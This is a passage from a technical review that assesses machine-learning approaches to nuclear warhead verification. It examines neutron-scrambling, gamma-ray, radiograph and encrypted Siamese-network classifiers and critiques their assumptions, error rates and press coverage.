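The two fakes with altered cores produced clearly fewer neutrons than the genuine warhead, as expected after such large cuts. Lyu and colleagues do not show what happens if the host removes only half a kilogram. By the listed masses, the genuine core contains 11.6 kg of uranium-235 and the closer of these two fakes contains 7.7 kg. A network could separate them perfectly with a boundary at 8 kg or at 11 kg, and these examples do not determine which it would learn. With the lower boundary, a host could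 divert 3 kg more uranium-235 from each warhead without being detected.

### What counts as real

Lyu and colleagues label an object 1 if it contains fissile material with enough mass and enrichment to allow a chain reaction, and 0 otherwise. They do not state a threshold. Their test objects included loose pieces of uranium that look nothing like a warhead.

| Simulated object | Label |
|---|---|
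| Warhead model with its full uranium core | Real |
| Loose uranium of the same mass and enrichment | Real |
| Warhead model with enrichment cut to 49% | Fake |
| Loose uranium of the same mass as that fake, also at 49% | Fake |
| Warhead model with 4 kg of uranium removed | Fake |

They regard the network's acceptance of loose uranium as a success. If it accepts uranium in any shape, they argue, it is not relying on the warhead's design and so cannot reveal it. This is a reasonable argument about secrecy, but a network that accepts uranium in any shape does not test for a weapon. A host with plenty of enriched uranium could present some of it in a closed container and get credit for a warhead it had kept. The host would lose the uranium if the treaty required it to hand the material over, so the scheme might suit a treaty that limits fissile material, but it would not show that the host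 had dismantled a warhead.

The proposal is therefore closer to the attribute method than to the template method it sets out to improve. Lyu and colleagues write that the inspector can verify a warhead by checking the enrichment and mass of its uranium-235. The network estimates whether those two properties are high enough, and it shares the attribute method's difficulty of choosing a threshold.

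Using one network for several designs makes this difficulty worse. Suppose a host has one type of warhead with 12 kg of uranium and another with 20 kg (invented figures). A network that accepts the 12 kg type based on its fissile material would probably also accept the 20 kg type with several kilograms missing. The inspector could prevent this by using a different threshold for each declared type, but then the host would have to disclose roughly how much uranium each type contains.

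Lyu and colleagues also used other warhead designs, which they say they cannot publish. In one passage they put these designs and the loose uranium in the validation set, the data used to check a network during training, but in their conclusions they write that adding both to the sample library improved the network's ability to generalise. If the network trained on these objects, its success with them is weak evidence of how it would handle a design it had not trained on.

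### Whether a simple neutron count would do

The fakes give off clearly fewer neutrons, so adding up all the readings may be enough to identify them. The plate should not prevent this. Lyu and colleagues state that patterns with the same share of filled holes disturb the signal to the same degree, which is why the network can learn from many patterns at once.

Random counting error would be small. With the first hole pattern shown in the paper, each detector records about 23 to 83 neutrons. If the average is about 50, the 1,024 detectors record about 51,000 neutrons in total. The random error is the square root of that total, about 226 neutrons or 0.4%. Even if a fake lowered the total by only 5%, the drop would be more than ten times the random error.

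Placement would be a bigger problem. The number of source neutrons reaching the object falls with the square of its distance from the source, so moving it from 30 to 31 cm away lowers that number by about 6%. The total also depends on the layers around the core. The fission neutrons are energetic enough to split some of the uranium-238 in the depleted uranium layer, so two warheads with identical cores could give different totals.

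A network might learn to correct for some of this, but Lyu and colleagues do not compare theirs with a threshold on the total neutron count. If the threshold works as well, the parties could use a simple counter that either side can check. If the network does better, the improvement has to come from how the neutrons are spread across the array. Some of it might come only from correcting for uneven hole patterns, but the rest would come from information about the object that the plate was supposed to hide.

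Kowitt and colleagues tested a simple counting method on real uranium. They timed neutrons passing through a thin sample and counted them in two time windows, one where uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one where it does not. Dividing the first count by the second gave 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard errors. The second count guards against a host substituting another absorbing material, which a single total does not. Their circuit has about 500 simple components and no software. The test was easy because the samples were thin and at opposite extremes of enrichment, and the method still needs a reference warhead.

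Lyu and colleagues simulated only uranium. Plutonium would complicate the measurement because one of its isotopes, plutonium-240, splits spontaneously and emits roughly a thousand neutrons a second per gram. A bubble detector cannot distinguish these from the neutrons that the source sets off. The parties would have to measure again without the source and subtract the result, which adds random error. If the array recorded 60,000 neutrons with the source and 50,000 without it (invented figures), the difference would be 10,000 with a random error of √110,000, or 332. This is 3.3% of the difference, about eight times the error in the uranium example.

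A higher neutron count would not necessarily mean better weapons material, since plutonium with more plutonium-240 emits more neutrons of its own. The network would need new simulations covering different isotopic mixtures, and probably a second kind of measurement to tell those mixtures apart. Kowitt and colleagues expect to extend their method to plutonium by moving their time windows to its absorption lines, but they had no plutonium to test this on.

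### Joint training and a sealed program

Lyu and colleagues propose that the host and inspector build the network together. The host first declares data about its nuclear material. The inspector turns the declaration into computer models while the host supervises, and the two sides then jointly run the simulations and train the network. After training, they seal the program so that neither can alter it before the inspection.

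They also jointly prepare numbered polyethylene rods and bubble detectors. The inspector picks numbers at random, and the parties check that the equipment matches them. The host then builds the wall to its own random design and sets up the detectors. The inspector starts the neutron source, and the network outputs a classification based on the neutron counts.

This procedure has its own version of the golden copy problem, because everything the network learns about genuine warheads depends on the host's declaration. If the host declares 8 kg of uranium for a type that really has 12, the network will learn to accept 8, and the inspector has no independent way to check the figure.

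An honest host also has a problem, because simulating its real warheads would require details that it wants to keep secret, and the inspector would help write the models. The parties could use a public model such as Fetter's instead, but real warheads might then fall outside the training data. Lyu and colleagues do not say how much detail the declaration should contain.

Sealing the program would prevent later changes, but it would not remove a fault that one side had hidden in it during training. Lyu and colleagues also criticise existing information barriers for relying on complex electronics that could conceal a back door. They chose bubble detectors to avoid this, but their last step reintroduces the problem because the program has to run on a computer.

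### What sixteen rounds can rule out

The claim that a host has almost no chance of cheating comes from a standard illustration of zero-knowledge proofs. A ring-shaped tunnel has a locked door at the far end. Someone who says they know the password walks in by the left or right branch, unseen, and the checker then calls out the branch by which they must return. A person without the password can obey only half the time, so the chance of getting through 16 rounds is

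(1/2)¹⁶ = 1/65,536.

Lyu and colleagues give this figure for the tunnel and write that repeated warhead measurements work on the same principle. The principle does apply to tampered equipment. If a host tampered with half of the numbered sets, and the inspector's random choice exposed the cheating whenever it fell on the wrong set, the host would go undetected in each round with probability 1/2. But a fake warhead's chance of passing depends on what the network has learned about objects like it, not on a random choice.

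Let *q* be the probability that the network accepts a particular fake in one round. If only the hole pattern and the counting noise vary, and they do so independently from round to round, the fake passes *n* rounds with probability *q*ⁿ. For *q* = 1/2 and *n* = 16, this is again 1/65,536. If the network's decision boundary is in the wrong place and the fake falls well inside the accepted region, *q* is close to 1. With *q* = 0.999, the fake passes all 16 rounds 98% of the time.

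Averaging over many fakes can hide this. Suppose the network always accepts 5% of the kinds of fake a host might use, and accepts the other 95% half the time. The average acceptance rate in one round is 52.5%. Raising that average to the power of 16 suggests a risk of about 1 in 30,000, but the correct calculation treats each kind separately:

0.05 × 1¹⁶ + 0.95 × (1/2)¹⁶ ≈ 0.05.

So 1 in 20 fakes still gets through, whether after 16 rounds or 1,000. That figure also applies only if the host picks its fake at random. A host that knows which kinds of fake the network accepts, perhaps because it helped to train the network, would choose one and pass every time.

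Errors in the simulation also persist from round to round. If the program slightly miscalculates how explosives slow neutrons, every reading from a warhead with a lot of explosive will be off in the same direction. The simulated scene that Lyu and colleagues describe contains only the source, object, plate and detectors. A real room also has a floor and walls, which would scatter neutrons back in all 16 rounds. Changing the rods doesn't correct these errors. It mainly reduces the effect of unlucky patterns and counting noise, and the noise was already small.

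More rounds can also make an honest host more likely to fail. If each round has an independent 1% chance of rejecting a genuine warhead, and the warhead must pass all 16 rounds, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The parties could require only 14 passes instead, but they would need to know the network's error rates to choose such a rule.

Repeated rounds may also weaken the secrecy. Over many random patterns, each hole is filled about 60% of the time, so the average plate acts like a uniform sheet. An inspector who averaged the readings would see a blurred version of the round patch again. Averaging over 16 independent patterns would reduce the random variation caused by the rods to a quarter of that in a single round. Lyu and colleagues argue that the inspector cannot reconstruct the design without knowing the hole pattern, but they do not test this against averaging.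 A host could seal the detector readings inside the instrument, which would amount to building an information barrier.

### What the press added

The paper came out in April 2025, and newspapers covered it at the end of May. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, reported "millions" of simulated components and "extremely high accuracy". The Russian state news agency TASS repeated both claims.

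Lyu and colleagues describe a large library of labelled simulations without stating its size, and they report no error rate. Millions of runs would be feasible. If each took a minute, 100 processor cores could complete three million in about three weeks. But their published evidence consists of a few simulated readings shown side by side, with the comment that the real and fake objects look different.

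The developers published no accuracy figure, and their training procedure would have made one hard to interpret. They check the trained network on a test set, and if the error rate is too high, they change the starting parameters and train again. Repeating this on the same test set makes it more likely that a network will pass by chance. Suppose every version has a true error rate of 5%, and passing requires at most two errors on 100 test objects. A single version would pass about 12% of the time. If the results were independent, at least one of ten versions would pass about 70% of the time, and the developers would then report an error rate of 2% or less.

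The coverage also gave the impression that the network had learned from real warheads. According to The Star, the project had cleared the first of three hurdles, training and testing on sensitive data that included real warhead specifications. The other two were convincing the Chinese military that the system would not leak secrets and persuading other countries to adopt it. Donlon (2025), in *China develops world's first nuclear warhead detector to identify decoys*, also wrote that the researchers had needed details of real warheads. Lyu and colleagues withhold some of their designs, and those may resemble real weapons, but they do not claim to have used real specifications and report no measurements of physical objects.

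Digital Watch's *China creates AI to detect real nuclear warheads* reported that repeated tests reduce the chance of deception to nearly zero, which is true of the person in the tunnel. Sify credited Tsinghua University with a system that uses gamma rays and X-rays to build a 3D model of a warhead's contents. Lyu and colleagues use neither gamma rays nor X-rays, and their plate is meant to prevent anyone from building such a model.

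The claim to be first is also doubtful, because Komkov and colleagues had already published their classifier for weapons-grade material in 2023. The Star traced the scheme to a protocol that Chinese and American scientists had proposed together more than a decade earlier. This may refer to the work of Yan Jie, who came to Princeton University from China's Academy of Engineering Physics and wrote about warhead authentication there with Alexander Glaser. The scrambling wall comes from Yan's later paper.

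Other researchers have hardly responded. Kowitt and colleagues mention the Chinese paper in one sentence, as a sign of international interest in this kind of verification, and do not assess it. As of late 2026, there seems to have been no independent replication or detailed critique, and no experimental follow-up from Lyu and colleagues. They could run a first experiment without a warhead. They chose the americium-lithium source partly because their laboratory already had one, so they could place uranium samples of known mass and enrichment behind a real plate and compare the bubble counts with the simulation. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes an earlier template experiment that counted up to 1,200 real bubbles, and also calls for further tests with nuclear material.

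## Sandia's classifiers for gamma rays and radiographs

The Beijing scheme protects the host's secrets by scrambling neutrons before they reach the detectors. Two overlapping teams at Sandia (Padilla and colleagues, and Komkov and colleagues) tried to get the same protection from the classifier itself. Their detector would measure the energy of every gamma ray, but the program would immediately convert each energy into small changes to a few running totals and then discard it. The instrument's memory would never hold the full gamma spectrum, so nobody could copy it.

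### One gamma ray at a time

Padilla describes a simple early version of the idea in *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information*. Before the inspection, the developers give each energy channel a weight. The weight is +1 if gamma rays of that energy suggest the target material, −1 if they suggest something else, and 0 if they are little evidence either way. When a gamma ray arrives, the program adds the weight of its channel to a running total. At the end, it compares the total with a threshold.

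Suppose ten gamma rays arrive, with five in channels weighted +1, three in channels weighted 0 and two in channels weighted −1. The total is 3. A split of four, five and one would also give 3, so someone who sees only the total cannot tell which split occurred. A real measurement has far more channels and far more ways to reach the same total.

Padilla, Valencia and colleagues (2020) built a detector that worked this way in *Prototype for Unclassified Radioisotope Algorithm*. Earlier treaty verification research had also used linear methods of this general type, including for neutron imaging in *Linear models to perform treaty verification tasks for enhanced information security* (MacGahan, Kupinski and colleagues, 2016).

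The linear classifier of 2023 keeps four totals, one for each class: weapons-grade uranium, weapons-grade plutonium, layers of both with at least one of them weapons-grade, and everything else. The weights can now be any number, and training chooses them. When a gamma ray lands in channel *i*, the total for each class *k* changes by

sₖ ← sₖ + wₖᵢ.

The detector stops after a fixed number of gamma rays, so that strong and weak sources give comparable totals. The program divides each total by that number, adds a constant for each class, and picks the class with the highest score.

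Padilla and colleagues could train on complete simulated spectra because the same weights give the same scores when applied one gamma ray at a time. Three gamma rays in a channel with weight 2 add 2 + 2 + 2 to the score, which is the same as multiplying a count of 3 by 2. This works only if the program does nothing except multiply by fixed weights and add. Squaring, for example, breaks the equivalence, because (1 + 1)² is 4 but 1² + 1² is 2. Neural networks rely on nonlinear steps like this, so an ordinary network would need the whole spectrum before it could compute its scores.

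Komkov and colleagues got around this by splitting the program in two. The first part is linear and updates a longer list of totals, called the buffer. For a gamma ray in channel *i*, each buffer total *j* changes by

aⱼ ← aⱼ + wᵢⱼ.

After the last gamma ray, a small neural network uses the finished buffer to predict whether the object contains weapons-grade material. The network is the only part with nonlinear steps, and it never receives the spectrum.

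### Making the buffer hard to read

Komkov and colleagues trained both parts together with two aims. One was to classify correctly, by minimising the usual loss −ln(*p*). The other was to make the spectrum hard to recover, by maximising the average squared difference between the true spectrum *x* and a reconstruction *x*′,

(1/*n*) Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)², with *x*′ = *W*⁺(*a* − *b*).

Here *n* is the number of channels, *a* is the finished buffer, *b* is a constant, and *W*⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of weights. Many spectra would produce the same buffer, and the pseudo-inverse gives the one whose squared values have the smallest sum. The team showed a large selection of these reconstructions to human analysts, who could not identify any of them.

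This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of secrecy. The pseudo-inverse does not take physics into account, so it can return negative counts and shapes that no mixture of isotopes could produce. A determined spy would simulate many candidate objects, calculate the buffer for each, and keep those that matched. Describing a layered sphere's materials, thicknesses and isotopes takes perhaps 20 numbers, so a buffer of several hundred totals could in principle be enough to determine them. Komkov and colleagues left a rigorous proof to a later paper. Their statement about the analysts also covers only buffers of up to 512 totals, and their most accurate classifier used 1,024.

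The linear classifier's four totals reveal much less to a spy than 1,024 totals do, and they are easier for the inspector to check. With 8,127 channels and four classes, the linear classifier has about 32,500 weights, and anyone can plot them against energy to see which gamma rays count for or against each material. The first part of the 1,024-total version has about 8.3 million weights.

Padilla and colleagues assume that the inspector may have access to the linear classifier's scores as well as its weights. The spectra they rebuilt from these with the pseudo-inverse were unrecognisable. With the buffered classifier, the inspector would see only the final class, so the buffer matters mainly if someone gains access to the instrument's memory. But that intruder might also record the gamma rays as they arrive and so obtain the full spectrum, so the host would still have to certify the electronics.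 The 2020 prototype sent data on every gamma ray to a Windows 10 computer, and its developers said that they had not chosen the hardware with authentication in mind.

### Random spheres as stand-ins for warheads

Both teams trained their classifiers on the random layered spheres of Nelson and Sokkappa and calculated the spheres' gamma spectra with GADRAS. Komkov and colleagues had 72,857 examples for training, a tenth of which they set aside to monitor progress, and 8,096 for testing. About 60% were not weapons-grade. Padilla and colleagues had 41,595 examples for training and 5,136 for testing.

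The Nelson and Sokkappa method gives a range for each ingredient. The weapons-grade plutonium weighs 0.5 to 10 kg and is up to 20 years old, and the highly enriched uranium weighs at least 1 kg and is up to 65 years old. Age matters because the decay products also emit gamma rays. Padilla and colleagues gave a tenth of their models two layers of fissile material, but had to discard many of these because the sphere would have sustained a growing chain reaction. The teams made each harmless mixture from up to three of the 184 isotopes in a GADRAS library.

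Because the recipe contains no weapon designs, any state can inspect it, object to it, generate its own examples and retrain the classifier. An inspector who does this can look for a hidden fault without relying on the host's word. If the training data were secret, only the host could run this check.

The examples can be open and still not resemble warheads. *Nuisance Source Population Modeling for Radiation Detection System Analysis* describes a related model of harmless sources and compares it with measured spectra from cargo and traffic screening. The inspector has no measured spectra from weapons to compare with the simulated ones.

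The weapons-grade labels are also a problem. Komkov and colleagues count plutonium as weapons-grade at 94% plutonium-239, and uranium at 90% uranium-235 or more. In the ranges Padilla and colleagues list, uranium enrichment varies continuously from 20% to 92%, so the classifier has to separate uranium at 89% from uranium at 90%, although their spectra are nearly identical. The plutonium examples come in only three mixtures, with 93.6% (which rounds to 94%), 59% and 49% plutonium-239. A classifier could therefore put its boundary almost anywhere from 60% to 93% and still get every plutonium example right, so we can infer little from the 94% threshold about how it would classify plutonium at 80%.

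The labels also do not depend on mass. Half a kilogram and ten kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium both count as positive examples. Scaling each spectrum to the same total also removes most of the information about source strength. A pass would mean the object contains some weapons-grade material. Padilla and colleagues list minimum mass and the presence of high explosive among the attributes they might add.

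### Between 83% and 89% on clean spectra

The linear classifier was right 83.1% of the time about whether an object contained weapons-grade material. When it sorted objects into four classes, its accuracy, weighted by class, fell to 73.0%. Padilla and colleagues compared it with standard methods that can use the whole spectrum. The best of these, a decision tree, also scored 83.1% on the simpler question, so by that comparison, working one gamma ray at a time did not reduce accuracy.

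The buffered classifier scored about 86%, and the same kind of network without a buffer scored 89%. Komkov and colleagues describe the three-point difference as a modest loss in exchange for security. The gap between the linear and buffered versions is harder to interpret, because the two versions used different data sets. The gap is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test examples, but some of it may come from the larger training set.

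The linear classifier's most common mistake was classifying other sources as weapons-grade uranium. Most of the gamma rays from highly enriched uranium are weak and below 200 keV, so even a little shielding makes it hard to identify. Much of the "everything else" class was uranium enriched to just below the 90% cutoff. An inspector may not care whether the uranium in a declared warhead is enriched to 89% or 90%, so some of these errors are harmless, but the overall score does not separate them from the serious ones.

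All three scores come from idealised spectra of perfect spheres, or of point sources inside spherical shielding, with perfect energy calibration, one background and no counting noise. The lack of noise could matter a good deal. If a detector stops after a million gamma rays, as the 2020 prototype did, the average channel records about 120, with a random error of about 9%. A few channels record most of the gamma rays, so most channels record far fewer than 120. A classifier trained without noise may rely on small differences in the low-count channels that a real measurement could not resolve.

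Padilla and colleagues suggest handling this with a minimum count rate, commonly three standard deviations above background. That would be a low bar. The 2020 prototype used the same rule, with an estimated background of 123 counts per second, which puts the minimum at

123 + 3√123 ≈ 156.

For an object that barely qualified, 79% of the gamma rays would come from the room. The classifier would then depend heavily on the room's background matching the simulation's, and the losses measured at Pacific Northwest show how much a smaller mismatch can reduce performance.

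### An inspection of 100 warheads and 10 decoys

Suppose a host presents 100 genuine warheads and 10 decoys, and the buffered classifier is right 86% of the time for each kind. On average, it rejects 100 × 0.14 = 14 genuine warheads and accepts 10 × 0.14 = 1.4 decoys. It also rejects the other 8.6 decoys, so 62% of the 22.6 rejected objects are genuine. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one decoy is 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or 78%.

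| Classifier | Accuracy in each class | False alarms among 100 warheads | False acceptances among 10 decoys | Chance that at least one decoy passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 83.1% | 16.9 | 1.7 | 84% |
| With buffer | 86% | 14 | 1.4 | 78% |
| Without buffer | 89% | 11 | 1.1 | 69% |

Even 95% accuracy would mean five false alarms and a 40% chance of missing at least one decoy.

The 86% is an average over the two classes, so the rates for warheads and decoys could differ. A classifier that passes 95% of warheads and catches 77% of decoys would also average 86%, and would give 5 false alarms and 2.3 false acceptances. Reversing the rates would give 23 false alarms and 0.5 false acceptances. The parties could move between such outcomes by changing the classifier's threshold.

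The test spectra had no counting noise, so none of the errors were due to chance, and measuring the rejected warheads again would rarely clear them. The 14 false alarms would probably not be spread evenly, because real arsenals contain a small number of designs, each built many times. If the 100 warheads belong to four designs with 25 of each, and each design has an 86% chance of falling on the right side of the boundary, there is a 55% chance (0.86⁴) of no false alarms and a 45% chance of at least 25. A host could find out in advance by privately running the classifier on its own weapons, and would presumably refuse to accept one that rejected a quarter of them. For decoys, the arithmetic overestimates how many the inspector would catch, because it assumes that they resemble random examples from the training set.

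### The test with barium and radium

Sandia tested the earlier fixed-weight method on real sources. The 2020 prototype had a caesium iodide crystal about 5 cm across, which blurs the peaks much more than the germanium detector in the later simulations. The developers had no access to weapons material for the test, so they substituted barium-133, which also emits several low-energy gamma rays. They used radium-226 to represent material with higher-energy gamma rays, such as uranium or thorium. The sources were so weak that collecting a million gamma rays took hours.

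The first trials failed because the program reported every measurement as a match. It had thousands of sets of weights, each designed to distinguish barium or radium from one other simulated source, and it reported a match if any set passed its threshold. If 1,000 independent comparisons each had a 1% chance of a false match (invented figures), at least one false match would be almost certain.

Padilla and colleagues then counted how often the individual comparisons were right, using six sources both measured and simulated.

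| Target and data | Accuracy | Wrongly reported the target | Correctly reported the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barium, simulated | 83% | 12.5% | 63.7% |
| Barium, measured | 77% | 21.0% | 63.7% |
| Radium, simulated | 72% | 12.5% | 9.8% |
| Radium, measured | 72% | 21.0% | 14.8% |

False matches were about two-thirds more common on the measured spectra. Padilla and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to a wrong amplifier setting and to other radioactive sources in the laboratory, which raised the background. They consider both problems minor, which may be true of the physics, but inspectors could easily run into both at a weapons site, where other warheads may be stored nearby.

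The accuracy column overstates how well the method worked, because only one source in six was the target and a program that never reported a match would have scored 83%. The radium comparisons were more likely to report radium when it was absent than when it was present.

In a larger simulated test, the best result for barium was 94% accuracy with 5% false matches, after the team removed all but the strongest sources. The best result for radium was 66% accuracy with 26% false matches. Yet according to the report's summary, the team demonstrated over 95% accuracy and under 5% false matches for both. The barium result is also uncertain, because accuracy rises from 90% to 94% in the report as the weaker sources are removed, but falls from 90% to 65% in Padilla's poster.

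This test shows that the basic procedure runs on ordinary hardware, and that a method that was very good at telling two simulated sources apart could fail with a wider range of sources. It does not measure the accuracy of the 2023 classifiers, which use learned weights and a simulated germanium detector.

In the summary of the project's final report, *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, Padilla, Siefert and colleagues claim over 90% accuracy at identifying weapons-grade material. They describe a system that can take data from common gamma detectors, but do not say whether that figure is for simulated or measured spectra. In their 2023 conference slides, Padilla and colleagues still listed a prototype, neutron data and other detector types as future work. There seems to be no published test of the learned classifiers on measurements of a real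 source, including plutonium or enriched uranium.

### Finding a component in an X-ray image

A classifier trained to find weapons-grade material may also accept that material in a plain container. An X-ray image, or radiograph, could provide evidence that the object also has the parts of a weapon. *An Information Barrier for Radiography Image Verification* describes an earlier Sandia system that looks for distinctive features an object's radiograph shares with a reference set. Its developers tried it on items that looked identical from outside but lacked important internal parts. Because it is a template method, it still needs a reference that the inspector trusts.

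*Object Detection of Components in a Radiograph for Treaty Verification* (Marshall, Komkov and Brubaker, 2023) replaced the reference with a trained network. The host and inspector agree on a component that the object should contain. The developers take radiographs of non-secret objects, digitally insert the component, and train an image-recognition network to determine whether it is there. Marshall and colleagues report that the network can then detect the component in a sensitive image, although it was trained only on non-secret backgrounds.

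The insertion is fairly simple because the shares of X-rays that pass through successive layers multiply. The share that passes through a thickness *t* of material is exp(−μ*t*), where μ measures how strongly the material absorbs X-rays. If the background lets through 20% at some point in the image and the component lets through 50%, the combined image should show 10% there. This calculation leaves out X-rays that scatter inside the object and blur the image, which could be a serious omission for something as dense as a warhead.

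The network could also learn to detect signs of the insertion instead of the component, for example if inserted components are slightly sharper than their surroundings. It would then score well on other inserted images but fail on real ones, as Sandia's manipulator-arm classifier failed on photographs. Developers could check for this without a warhead by inserting unrelated objects into the "absent" images in the same way, and by photographing real components inside ordinary machinery.

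The developers need to know what the component looks like, so the host has to pick one it is willing to reveal. The more ordinary the component, the more easily a cheating host could put one in a dummy. A radiograph shows shape and absorption but does not identify isotopes, so at best it would complement the gamma measurement.

The image network has to examine the picture as a whole, so it cannot discard its data as they arrive, as the gamma classifiers do, and the secret image must be stored at least briefly. The feature-matching system dealt with this by running the sensitive and non-sensitive steps on different hardware. Sandia has also built a simple prototype that encrypts data from a mock warhead so that inspectors can take the record away. According to *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control*, they could evaluate it at a time and place of their choice without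 seeing the original measurement.

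## A network that compares two objects under encryption

Sandia's gamma classifiers protect the host's secrets by discarding each reading right after using it. Turturica and Iancu (2023), at a nuclear physics laboratory near Bucharest, proposed keeping the whole measurement but encrypting it, and running a neural network on the encrypted numbers (*Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*). Unlike Sandia's classifiers, their network takes measurements of two objects, one of which the parties already accept as genuine, and estimates whether the objects match.

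### Gamma rays that only certain isotopes absorb

The measurement relies on nuclear resonance fluorescence. A nucleus can absorb a gamma ray whose energy matches one of its internal energy levels, and it then gives the energy back as new gamma rays. The probability of absorption near a level at energy Eᵣ is proportional to

1 / [(*E* − Eᵣ)² + (Γ/2)²],

where *E* is the energy of the gamma ray and Γ is the natural width of the level, about 0.01 eV for heavy isotopes. The thermal motion of the nuclei widens this to about 1 eV, and a germanium detector blurs the resulting line to about 1,000 eV. The lines of one isotope are usually more than 10,000 eV apart, so the detector can still separate them.

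Each isotope has its own set of lines. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* covers an energy range in which uranium-238 has strong lines at 2.176, 2.209 and 2.245 MeV, aluminium-27 has one at 2.212 MeV, and lead has none. A host could replace a uranium layer with a thicker layer of lead of the same mass per unit area, but the lead would not produce uranium's lines.

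The group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that developed this kind of verification hides the data physically. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) explains that the beam passes through the object and then hits a foil whose composition only the host knows, and that the detector records gamma rays from the foil. The inspector sees a spectrum that depends on both the object and the foil.

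Turturica and Iancu leave out the foil and point eight detectors at the object itself. The beam scans a square 19.45 cm wide at 900 points, and at each point every detector sorts gamma rays between 1.68 and 2.62 MeV into 750 energy channels. The resulting 5.4 million numbers per object roughly map where each isotope is. No host would show them to an inspector, so the scheme's secrecy depends on the encryption.

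### Two branches with the same weights

A Siamese network consists of two copies of one network with identical weights. One copy processes the reference measurement and the other processes the object under inspection. The early layers look for patterns across energy channels at each point of the scan, and later layers combine neighbouring points to capture shape. Each copy ends with a list of 720 numbers, *u* for the reference and *v* for the new object. The final layer turns the differences between them into a score from 0 to 1:

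*p* = *S*(Σ wᵢ |uᵢ − vᵢ| + *c*), with *S*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant *c*. In an invented example with three numbers per object, every weight is −3 and *c* is 2. If *u* and *v* are both (2, 5, 1), the differences are zero and *p* = *S*(2) = 0.88. If *v* is instead (2, 4, 1), one difference is 1 and *p* = *S*(2 − 3) = *S*(−1) = 0.27.

This structure should help with designs missing from the training data. Two identical measurements always produce *u* = *v*, so the score is *S*(*c*) whatever the object is. A classifier trained to recognise warheads may reject a genuine one because its design is unfamiliar, but unfamiliarity alone cannot make a Siamese network do so. Turturica and Iancu add that the network does not have to use its capacity to memorise where particular peaks are. Some simulation errors should also matter less. For example, if the real detectors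 blur peaks more than the simulated ones did, they do so for both objects.

The protection against false acceptance is weaker, because two different objects can also produce the same 720 numbers. If no training object had a thin outer layer, for example, the network may never have learned to respond to one, and it could pass a decoy that lacks the layer. Real measurements of matching objects also differ slightly because of counting noise and positioning, so the network has to learn from the simulations how much difference to tolerate.

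With this method, the parties again need a golden copy for each design. In the proposed procedure, the inspector arrives at the host's site with a genuine warhead "authenticated by other means". It would have to be one of the host's own weapons, and fully establishing that it is genuine would require classified knowledge of how the host keeps custody of its stockpile, according to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*. But a network that compares shape as well as composition could reject the loose uranium that Lyu and colleagues' network accepts.

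### Training on isotopes that do not exist

Turturica and Iancu generated all their data with Geant4, the Monte Carlo program that Lalor and colleagues used for their harder test. The simulations took about 30 days on 300 processor threads.

The training data came from 100 random scenes. Each contained an object with three layers, a light one representing explosive between two heavy ones representing uranium and plutonium. The layers formed nested spheres, nested cylinders, a row of cylinders or a stack of plates. The program also chose the resonance lines at random, so the isotopes were imaginary and the network could not memorise the lines of plutonium.

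Turturica and Iancu then made eight pairs of measurements from each scene. Four pairs counted as matches despite small differences: the beam had a wider spread of energies, the object had moved, the isotopes had changed by less than 10%, or one measurement had the wider beam and the other the small isotopic change. The other four counted as decoys: one had a different shape, one had different resonance lines, and two had an isotopic change of more than 10%, one with the wider beam and one without. Seventy scenes supplied 560 pairs for training. The remaining 30 supplied 240 pairs, which were used to pick the best version of the network, so its accuracy on those pairs is not an independent result.

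The final test used a published model of a Soviet warhead. Fichtlscherer and colleagues recount that in 1989 the Soviet Union let independent American scientists measure the gamma spectrum of a nuclear weapon, in what became known as the Black Sea experiment, and that researchers involved later published theoretical models of a simplified warhead. The version in this test has a plutonium sphere surrounded by a layer of explosive, with a layer of highly enriched uranium around that.

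| Simulated object | Change from the reference |
|---|---|
| Warhead model, simulated twice | None |
| Fuel-grade plutonium | Plutonium-240 raised from 5% to 14% |
| Reactor-grade plutonium | Plutonium-240 raised from 5% to 25% |
| Uranium core | Highly enriched uranium in place of plutonium |
| Thinner explosive | One scan step removed, about 0.65 cm |
| Much thinner explosive | Two scan steps removed, about 1.3 cm |
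| Row of cylinders | Shape |
| Stack of plates | Shape |

With versions that had a wider beam or a shifted position, these objects gave 32 pairs.

Turturica and Iancu assumed the method's 10% sensitivity limit rather than measuring it. The limit also needs a clearer definition. Replacing weapons-grade plutonium with fuel-grade lowers the share of plutonium-239 from 95% to 86%, a drop of 9 percentage points, or about 9.5% in relative terms, but nearly triples the share of plutonium-240. The test counts this swap as a decoy. A treaty would have to specify which isotope the limit refers to, because the network learns to accept any change below it. If the limit applied to the amount of plutonium-239, a host that held back 9% from each warhead would have a full warhead's worth after 12 warheads.

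### Thirty right out of 32

The network judged 30 of the 32 pairs correctly (93.8%), which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 79% to 99%. Turturica and Iancu restricted its weights to −1 and 1 to make encryption easier, and they say early results with ordinary weights were better.

This is better evidence about new designs than a random split of one data set would give, because neither the warhead model nor its isotopes appeared in training. But the new objects still resembled the training objects. The warhead model has the same heavy-light-heavy layers as every training object, and nested spheres were one of the training shapes. Most of the decoys also came from categories in the training data. The decoys with thinner explosive layers were probably the closest to a new kind.

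The result is weak evidence of how the network would perform with real detectors, because the same program simulated the training and test data. To save computing time, Turturica and Iancu also simulated a beam that contained only photons at the resonance energies, a shortcut that could matter a lot. A real broad beam spreads its photons over the 940,000 eV of the measured range, and ten lines, each about 1 eV wide, cover only 10 eV of it. By this rough count, one photon in about 100,000 can trigger a resonance, and many of the others scatter and add background. In MIT's physical experiment, the peaks stood on top of such a background. Each simulated point received 40 million photons. A real broad beam would need around four trillion to supply as many at the right energies, though a narrower beam would waste fewer.

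Turturica and Iancu recommend training first on realistic simulations and then on experimental measurements, the approach that brought Lalor and colleagues from about 75% to 95% with ordinary sources.

### Calculating with encrypted numbers

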